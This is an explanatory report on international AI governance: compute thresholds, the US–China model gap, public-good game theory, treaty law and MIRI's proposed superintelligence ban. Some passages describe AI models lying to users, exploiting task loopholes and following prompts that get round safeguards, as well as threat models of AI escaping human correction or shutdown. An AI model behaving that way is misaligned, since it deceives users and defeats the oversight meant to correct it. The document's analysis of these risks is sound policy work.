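# International cooperation among governments on AI development: the public-good argument, treaties and their limits

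## Who builds advanced AI, and what governments can agree on

International cooperation on AI development means governments deciding together, by treaty or a looser agreement, how frontier AI systems are built and whether some should be built at all. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and private companies build nearly all of them. As of late 2026, the leaders are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with several Chinese developers some months behind. No treaty limits how powerful a system any of them may build.

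The case for an international treaty on AI development is that companies profit from building better systems, but a bad enough accident with one would hurt people in every country, including those with no AI industry. People disagree about whether governments would handle that danger better than companies do, and about what sort of agreement would help.

### Training and compute

A modern AI model is a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To train a model, a developer feeds it text and has it predict the next word. A program compares each prediction with the real text, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one, and repeats this over trillions of words. The model then attempts real tasks, such as repairing software, and the program adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

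Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. Large training runs take 10^25 operations or more, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A good AI chip is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, ten thousand chips would need 10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 10^4) = 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days. In practice it takes about a month, because chips in large runs often reach only about 40% of their rated speed.

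Training an advanced AI model takes a large building full of expensive chips and enough electricity for a small town, so lawmakers have used compute as a rough stand-in for danger. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the authorities supervise or forbid a project. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a California law of 2025 uses 10^26.

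Training compute becomes a less reliable measure of a model's capability over time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about a fifth as many. DeepSeek-R1 still scored much higher on the group's combined index of capabilities, 139 against 126. A threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore have covered GPT-4 but not the more capable DeepSeek-R1. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a treaty capping training compute would not pause AI, even if the cap were below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under it.

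### Who is ahead, and by how much

Artificial Analysis (2026), which scores AI models on a range of tests, ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five places in late October, with Google next. By early December, the three companies held nearly all of the top ten places, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), a column by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are the other leading Chinese developers.

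The United States and China differ more in private AI investment than in model performance. Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), put private investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, excluding state spending. The two governments may also have different goals. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through factories, hospitals and public offices, not to build artificial general intelligence. His claim is about state policy, and Chinese companies may have other goals.

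Advanced models are also divided into closed and open-weight. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this divide partly overlaps with the national one.

To measure either gap in months, analysts usually find the day a leading model first reached the follower's score and count the time between the two. Several groups do this regularly. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026) and later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI keeps a running list of estimates in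 *Open-weight models*. The most recent figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Comparison | Date | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, general index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, CAISI's tests | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| The same model, DeepSeek's choice of tests | April 2026 | about 2 months | CAISI |
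| GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and US models, hacking | June 2026 | about 4 months | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, general index | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed model, general index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

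Much of this spread comes from the choice of test. When the questions are public, a developer can train on them, on purpose or by accident, and can also choose which results to publish. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index on 23 October, second to a rival with 58. Four days later a new version of the index came out, with 60% of its weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Kimi scored 46 on the new version, while the leader stayed at 58. The new version also changed the mix of tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole drop. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger gap on private tests, where open models trailed by 8 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

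The gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the skill tested and the unit used, so people can choose figures that make the race look close or not close. In the CAISI evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of hard science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 32% on a set of hacking puzzles, against 71% for GPT-5.5. The AI Index found a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in the spring. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes a UK–US study that in July gave Kimi K3 32.2% on hacking and the top American models an average of 76.2%.

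The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, because time had passed without a new release. All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

On private tests, which deserve more trust than public ones, Chinese models have mostly lagged American ones by 6–8 months. Nobody estimates the current gap in years, so a leader that stopped alone would not stay ahead for long, which matters for any agreement. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that open models' lag on hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Qi suspects the gap will grow because American companies now use their best models to develop the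 next ones, but concedes that the evidence is not yet sufficient.

### What governments can and cannot control

Governments have strong control over hardware. Very few companies can design or manufacture the best AI chips, and those companies need export licences. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Qi lists this first among the current constraints on Chinese developers. Governments also make the law on their own territory, so they can require a licence for a training run, inspect a data centre, refuse it a power connection, or prosecute its owners.

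They have much less control over knowledge. Researchers publish methods and change employers. Capabilities also spread through distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that teams linked to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. Qi adds that the companies have not publicly confirmed all the details. Export officers cannot stop this kind of transfer at a port. Nor can anyone recall an open-weight model after its release. AISI warns that people can then remove its safeguards, copy it and run it where no one is monitoring its use.

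### What the agreements are meant to prevent

Proposed agreements aim mainly to prevent three dangers, all of which Finke lists. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. The worst case is human extinction. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task.

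Another is misuse, where the AI obeys a user who wants something terrible, such as an engineered pandemic. Smaller-scale misuse is already practical. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

AI could also lead to conflict between states. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to rush its own programme, or to attack while it still can. Finke also mentions unemployment, which a government can do a good deal about by itself, though it can do much less alone about a runaway system or a pandemic that starts abroad.

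### Public goods and two kinds of game

Economists call protection of this sort a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from benefiting and one person's use leaves no less for others. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks by. Free riding means benefiting from a public good without helping to provide it, like a neighbour who walks home under the lamp but never helps pay for the bulb. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask how far the idea fits advanced AI. Of the several kinds of public good, the one that concerns a treaty is mutual restraint, which everyone supplies by refraining from something.

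Whether restraint holds depends on what each side gains by breaking it. For example, two shop owners on the same street might both want Sundays off. If both close, each rates the outcome 3. If only one opens, that owner takes the other's customers and rates the outcome 4, while the other rates it 1. If both open, they split the trade, lose their Sunday and rate the outcome 2. Each owner does better by opening, whether the rival closes (4 instead of 3) or opens (2 instead of 1). So both open, and both are worse off than if they had closed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other side does.

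Now suppose the owners are tired, and a shared day off is worth 5 to each of them. Opening alone still brings 4, so each owner would rather close if the other does, and will open only out of fear that the other might open. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side does better by holding back if the other side does too.

Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about which of these games the United States and China are playing. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest, each would have a lot to gain by cheating, and an agreement would need penalties heavy enough to outweigh that gain. If superintelligence would escape its builder's control, neither country would benefit from building it first, and it might be enough for each to see that the other has really stopped. The technical facts are the same for both countries, but each government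 acts on what it believes, and their beliefs may differ.

### How a treaty comes to bind a company

A treaty is a written agreement that states accept as binding under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it. Joining usually takes two steps. First, a minister or head of government signs, which commits the state to little more than not undermining the treaty while it decides whether to join. Then the state ratifies the treaty, formally accepting its obligations under the state's own constitutional rules. In the United States, this requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. A state may sign a treaty without ratifying it. The United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996 and has never ratified it.

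A treaty binds states, not companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, so each member government has to turn its promise into national law. For an AI agreement, that might mean a statute that criminalizes training above a threshold, a licensing office, and inspectors with a right of entry. Companies answer to that law and to their own country's courts. An agreement among governments is therefore only as effective as its weakest national regulator, and a company based in a state that has not joined may not be covered at all.

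States can also leave. Many treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, and a state leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must name the extraordinary events that led to its decision. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. According to Finke, it allows withdrawal if all the parties agree, if they intended to permit it, or if the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis for joining, and the change radically transforms the parties' remaining obligations. Finke suggests that this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

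No world government can enforce an AI agreement. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that cheats or take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. Finke assumes that a great power that broke an AI agreement would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. Because that is a weak guarantee for something so important, much of the debate is about self-enforcing agreements, whose terms make it in each party's interest to join and comply.

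Many of the AI agreements that governments have announced are political declarations, which state shared intentions but, unlike treaties, create no legal duties. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A company pledge is legally weaker still, since the company can usually rewrite it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

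### Five positions

Supporters of a ban want states to forbid the development of superintelligence until there are good grounds to think people could control it. Others would settle for a supervised slowdown, in which development continues under a compute threshold and inspection, and the agreement specifies how the limits loosen and end. Some favor a joint project, sponsored and overseen by several governments, because they think the most dangerous work should happen in one place under shared control. Defenders of company-led development argue that companies working under ordinary national law understand the technology better than governments do, and that handing it to states would concentrate power in worse hands. Still others would not sign any agreement, because they expect rivals to cheat and think their own country is safest if it stays ahead.

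## Why safe AI is called a public good, and why that points to governments

Most supporters of an agreement start from an economic argument about who pays for AI safety and who benefits. Suppose a company could make its next model much safer by delaying its release for six months of testing. The company would bear the full cost, in salaries and in customers lost to faster rivals, but most of the benefit would go to people with no connection to it.

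Markets give companies some reason to be careful. A company that sells an unsafe product can lose sales and reputation, and may have to pay damages in court. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a company may still spend too little on safety if those losses are smaller than the harm. In a large enough disaster they will always be smaller, because a company can lose only what it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage and went bankrupt, its owners would lose 1% of that amount. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that invests heavily in safety may fall behind its competitors.

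*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this a classic free-rider problem, because each company benefits when the others are careful. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that one of them will make a catastrophic mistake.

A government has a whole population to protect, so it has reason to take much more of the harm into account than a company does, and it can order companies to slow down. In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, Shulman argues that the American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from racing to build an AI that might overthrow those governments, if they took the risk seriously enough.

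A government has little reason to consider harm to foreigners. A safety measure can be worthwhile for the world as a whole without being worthwhile for any country considering it, so countries free ride on each other much as companies do. A legislature can solve the problem for companies by making them all pay for safety. Countries have no legislature above them, so under the public-good argument they need a treaty.

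The public good is a low risk of disaster, which no country can keep to itself, though the means of achieving it can be ordinary private property. Blomquist and colleagues point out that chips, research money and skilled staff are all scarce, and that countries may want to keep their safety tools secret. The term "public good" has supporters on both sides of the US–China rivalry. In Venice in September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, urged the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". A Chinese report with nearly the same phrase as its title had come out at a Shanghai conference two months earlier.

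### How much a country stands to lose

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether a country's own losses would justify costly precautions. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over a century: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for an engineered pandemic. On these estimates, the combined risk is at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention even if they care only about people alive today.

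*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) does a similar calculation for AI alone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, far more than any AI company could lose by going bankrupt.

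Jones then works out how much of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk. In the model, people can either consume their income or spend a share *s* of it to lower a one-off risk of extinction. The best share satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With fairly cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 1.8% of its income each year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. According to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, the average came to slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending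 did no good.

These calculations show that a government has a strong motive to protect its people from AI, but not that it will do so. Both works argue that current spending is far too low by this standard. Jones's model also has a single decision-maker with no rivals. It assumes that someone will develop AI anyway, so it supports spending more on safety, which is different from slowing AI development.

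### Five kinds of global public good

Countries do supply some global public goods. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted these goods into five kinds, according to whose effort they depend on. Wulfsohn's *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016) applied this classification to AI, and Blomquist and colleagues use three of the five kinds.

| Kind | Supply depends on | Barrett's example | Hard to enforce? | Counterpart in AI |
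|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by anyone | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally | Research on controlling superintelligence |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort by anyone | Eradicating a disease | Usually | Securing model weights against theft |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's total effort | Limiting climate change | Yes | Costly safety tests in every country |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Banning nuclear tests | Yes | Not racing to superintelligence |
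| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers | No | A common format for reporting accidents |

If one country worked out how to control superintelligence, everyone could use the answer. Wulfsohn therefore expects some government to make a serious attempt, as long as it is not caught up in a race. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, notes that even this kind of good can be undersupplied, because each leader would rather another country paid. Partly for this reason, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint international research project with its own computing power and access to companies' models.

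Securing models is a weakest-link problem because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. Barrett puts securing nuclear materials in the same category. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to safety monitoring, which they think every country that develops or uses advanced AI will need.

The incentive to avoid a standard depends on what it costs to follow. If every country agrees on a format for reporting AI accidents, nobody gains much by using a different one. But if a standard requires months of expensive testing, a developer can save money by moving to a country without it. Blomquist and colleagues call this regulatory flight, and they classify developing safety standards as an aggregate effort that needs broad participation.

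Mutual restraint is the hard part. It needs little money, but each country must give up something it has both the means and a motive to do. A weak link is often a poor country that others can help, for example by paying for better guards at its data centres, but a country that breaks a promise not to race is likely to be rich and capable already. One country's cheating may also be enough to restart a race, whereas deflecting an asteroid requires only one country to succeed. Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties is about designing agreements that weaken the temptation to cheat.

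For Wulfsohn, mutual restraint means not racing to build superintelligence and not keeping its benefits for one country or one group within a country. Wulfsohn assumes that governments lead AI development, but companies lead it now. The reasoning still applies to the extent that governments can direct or stop their companies.

Norms might help where enforcement is weak. Wulfsohn cites the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No country has used them in war since 1945, even against enemies that had none. The taboo arose partly because governments understood how terrible a nuclear war would be, and Wulfsohn thinks a similar one could form around superintelligence if every power able to build it understood the danger as well. But a taboo on building AI would be harder to keep than one on using nuclear weapons, because a country might train a dangerous AI in secret, while everyone would notice a nuclear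 explosion.

### A worked example

A state might slow down when a company would not, though even a state might race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing costs a developer 10 and cuts the world's expected loss from an AI disaster by 1,000. A company that would bear 0.1% of the loss gains only 1 by slowing, which is less than the cost of 10, so it does not slow.

A state that would bear 4% of the loss, about the American share of the world's population, gains 40 and gives up 10. With no rival, it would slow its developers without a treaty. Blomquist and colleagues call actors like this a "privileged group" because they gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. But the state ignores the 96% of the benefit that goes to others. If slowing meant giving up 50 instead of 10, the state would refuse, although slowing would still leave the world 950 better off.

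If the state has a rival in the same position and slows while the rival races, it loses a further 60 by falling behind. Compared with both racing, slowing alone brings it 40 − 10 − 60 = −30. If both slow, each gains 40 from each slowdown and loses 10 from its own, which makes 40 + 40 − 10 = 70. A state that races while its rival slows gains 40 from the rival's slowdown, plus whatever its lead is worth.

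| One state's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | −30 |
| Race, if the lead is worth 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Race, if the lead is worth 20 | 60 | 0 |

When the lead is worth 60, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does (100 instead of 70, or 0 instead of −30). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and the world misses a net gain of 1,980 (2,000 in avoided losses minus 20 in costs). A treaty would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 30 for racing.

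When the lead is worth 20, each state prefers to slow if the other does (70 instead of 60), which makes this an assurance game. But a state that slows alone still gets −30. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is better when 70*p* − 30(1 − *p*) is more than 60*p*, or when *p* is above 75%. A treaty would have to make each side at least that confident that the other will slow.

The result also depends on how bad the disaster would be. If each slowdown cut the world's expected loss by more than 1,750, a state's 4% share of that reduction would exceed 70, enough to cover the cost of slowing and the 60 lost by falling behind. Each state would then slow even if its rival raced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

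A lead could be very valuable, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present system of independent states with a hierarchy it heads. A government that fears a rival will do this may risk everyone's lives. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it will choose the 10% risk, even though that risk falls on the whole world.

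### Do developers already bear the risk?

Some critics think the argument fails at its first step, because AI developers would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued this in comments on Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025). A factory can dump waste in a river and leave the harm to people downstream, but an AI company could not escape extinction, and its owners would also lose billions of dollars in shares. Barnett added that the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach everybody and not just the winner. On this view, companies already weigh much the same costs and benefits as society does, so disagreements about how fast to go are about the facts.

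In the example above, the company bears 0.1% of the world's loss. If it bore more than 1%, it would slow down even acting alone. Barnett in effect says that the true share is large.

Barnett relied on an earlier model by Jones, but Jones describes the companies differently, calling their position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" in the interview with Gilson. Each company reasons that it should keep developing AI because the others will do so regardless, and it may be safer than they are. Sharing the danger does not change this reasoning much, because a company that stops while others continue gives up all its profits and removes only part of the risk to its own staff.

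Shulman replied to Barnett with a further reason, which is that some AI leaders fear what their rivals would do with so much power. OpenAI began partly because Elon Musk was afraid of Google's leaders. Barnett answered that Musk is unusual and that most executives want ordinary profits. Barnett conceded that a small lead can make the difference between enormous profits and bankruptcy, and that AI would probably advance more slowly without competition, but argued that this effect is too weak to show that society would want a meaningfully slower pace.

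Neither side measured the size of that effect. But Barnett's argument is about extinction, and it is much weaker for smaller disasters. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals or make fake sexual images of real people, the model's developers are unlikely to be among the victims. Even for extinction, the developers' fear does not seem to stop them. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) mentions four people in the race who say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Grace doubts that coordinating to avoid dangerous AI is as hard as people assume.

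### The cost of waiting

Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would do. Barnett argued that even without competition, people would have strong reasons to develop AI quickly, because it could bring extraordinary wealth and much longer lives. Jones found in 2024 that if AI lowers death rates, it can be worth accepting a fairly large risk of extinction.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is about as generous an assumption as possible. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Jones cites a survey in which the typical AI researcher put that risk at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If the risk is 5%, a year's delay would have to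 remove about a seventh of it. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, removing about a seventieth would be enough.

A year spent testing a nearly finished system might well achieve that, but a year's pause long before anyone can build such a system might achieve very little. If only the leading country paused that early, it would also lose some of its lead. Shulman opposes such one-sided pauses because a closer race leaves everyone less time for safety work at the end.

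So slowing AI counts as a public good only if it prevents more harm than it causes by delaying benefits. The figure of 1,000 in the example must be net of those lost benefits, and it would be negative for someone who thinks the risk is tiny. People everywhere want to avoid extinction, but not all of them want slower AI. Anomaly similarly criticizes Barrett for treating a ban on genetic enhancement as a global public good when many people might not want one.

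### Safety research that also speeds up AI

Countries might also be reluctant to share safety research because some of it makes AI more powerful. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, researchers who learn to see what happens inside a model may catch it deceiving people, but they may also find out how to build a better one. A state that published such work could help a rival. A company could also describe ordinary product improvements as safety research to look responsible.

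Blomquist and colleagues answer that some safety work is fairly easy to separate. A country can share procedures for testing models, plans for responding to accidents and ways to shut a system down without revealing much. Research on making models do what people intend is harder to separate, and they suggest passing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries or publishing only part of them.

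This is a bigger problem for shared research than for mutual restraint. If a country publishes a way to control powerful models, it may help a rival build them. Agreeing not to train a model reveals no technical knowledge, although checking compliance could still expose some secrets.

### Who is responsible, and who gets the benefits

Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if AI safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk will feel less responsible for it. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will hold back their development, as they suspected of emissions limits. Climate negotiators responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but some must do more than others. The paper suggests starting with national and regional rules, which make it clearer who has to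 do what. Nuclear safety developed that way. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the United States tightened its own rules, and those changes later contributed to international standards.

A more serious objection is that governments may not be trustworthy. Wulfsohn expects political leaders who learn what superintelligence could do to try to seize it for their own country, or just for their allies at home. *The Manhattan Trap* applies this concern to democracies as well. A small group in the United States that controlled an AI stronger than any army would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreigners, and a coup would be much more likely to succeed.

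One answer is that governments can restrain AI developers without becoming developers themselves. A government that bans dangerous training runs gains some power over companies but does not gain a superintelligence, so the objection is much stronger against a national or joint government project than against a ban. Wulfsohn's answer is a treaty that requires countries to build AI safely and share the benefits fairly. But a country that already had superintelligence could ignore such a treaty, because the other members would have little left to threaten it with. Countries that want an enforceable promise to share need to put the safeguards in place before anyone has built superintelligence.

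## The case for a treaty that bans superintelligence for now

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fifteen-article treaty under which the United States and China would stop developing more capable general-purpose AI and get everyone else to stop too. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues published the proposal again in July 2026, in the proceedings of an AI safety conference.

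### Why stop now

A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules developers write line by line, and nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights or edit the weights to install a chosen goal. Models still lie to users, exploit loopholes in their tasks and follow prompts designed to get round their safeguards, although developers try to train them not to. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on track to solve the harder problem of controlling a superintelligence. When a current model misbehaves, a company can study the failure and retrain the model, but people might not recover from the first serious failure of a system able to overpower them.

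Failures in today's models are only indirect evidence about superintelligence, but the case for a ban does not depend on certainty. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. Governments already require the nuclear industry to take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

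Nobody knows how capable AI must be to become dangerous. Before training a model, developers cannot confidently predict what it will be able to do. Once AI can do AI research, each generation might help build the next, and capabilities could far exceed human level within months or a few years. A government that waited for proof of danger might get it too late, so Scher and colleagues would set a low limit early.

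One reckless project would be enough to cause the disaster, which makes this a weakest-link problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but no one else had to, the delay might last a couple of years. MIRI adds that a partial ban could raise the risk, because the most careful developers would stop while the least careful carried on.

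On this view, a lead in the race is worthless because the winner dies with everyone else. That makes the race an assurance game, though a government that expected to control its superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat.

### What members could and could not train

Article I of the proposed treaty commits each member not to build superintelligence, not to let anyone on its territory build it, and not to obstruct reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test an AI for that ability, so Article IV limits training compute instead.

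| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Free, with no report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs a report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban starts at about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, which is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties. People could keep using existing models, however large. Anyone can already download many of these, so the agreement does not require their recall, but it limits how much more they can be trained. The agency running the treaty could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

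Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They chose 10^24 because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and they wanted a margin for better methods. Under Article II, members will also presume that a developer that breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever it says it is doing.

### Chips and factories

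To enforce a training limit, governments need to know where the chips are. Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, register it and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

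Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running efficiently, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore do some of the training that the treaty supervises without being caught, but breaking the ban this way would be very slow.

Article VI applies similar monitoring to chip production. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Under Article VII, the agency would check how registered chips were used, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not verify.

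Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already allows international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement.

### Banned research

Limits on compute get weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take

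10^24 ÷ 3^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^19 operations,

which a single H100 could perform in about five hours. Even if the treaty slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, 16 H100s could train the same model in under two weeks. A halt lasting decades would therefore need control over research as well as chips, and the limits would probably have to come down too.

Article VIII restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose models, training spread across multiple sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. The agency would allow some of this research under monitoring and ban the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or help others do it. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

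Article IX requires each member to set up a national agency that stays in touch with researchers in related fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

### Who would run the treaty

Article III gives control to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and either can veto the agency's decisions. The agency's head can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Article XIII lets the agency test models trained within the limits to check whether the limits are still appropriate.

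Other countries would have little formal say. Article XIV lets them suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council alone decides. In return for joining, they could own and make AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that fewer decision-makers can respond faster. The Council could add members later.

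The consensus rule would let either of the two leading countries, the United States and China, block action against itself. Article X allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the Council has to approve each one, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Article XI gives an accused member five days to explain itself, after which the Council can order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Either country could block a ruling against itself here too. To check on the other, each would have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the other promises not to obstruct, and on whistleblowers, whom members promise to protect and shelter.

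MIRI's researchers also wrote *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft has the same training limits but a broader council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a simple majority can order an inspection. That would make it harder for a great power to shield itself from inspection, and probably harder to persuade one to sign.

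### Sanctions, force and withdrawal

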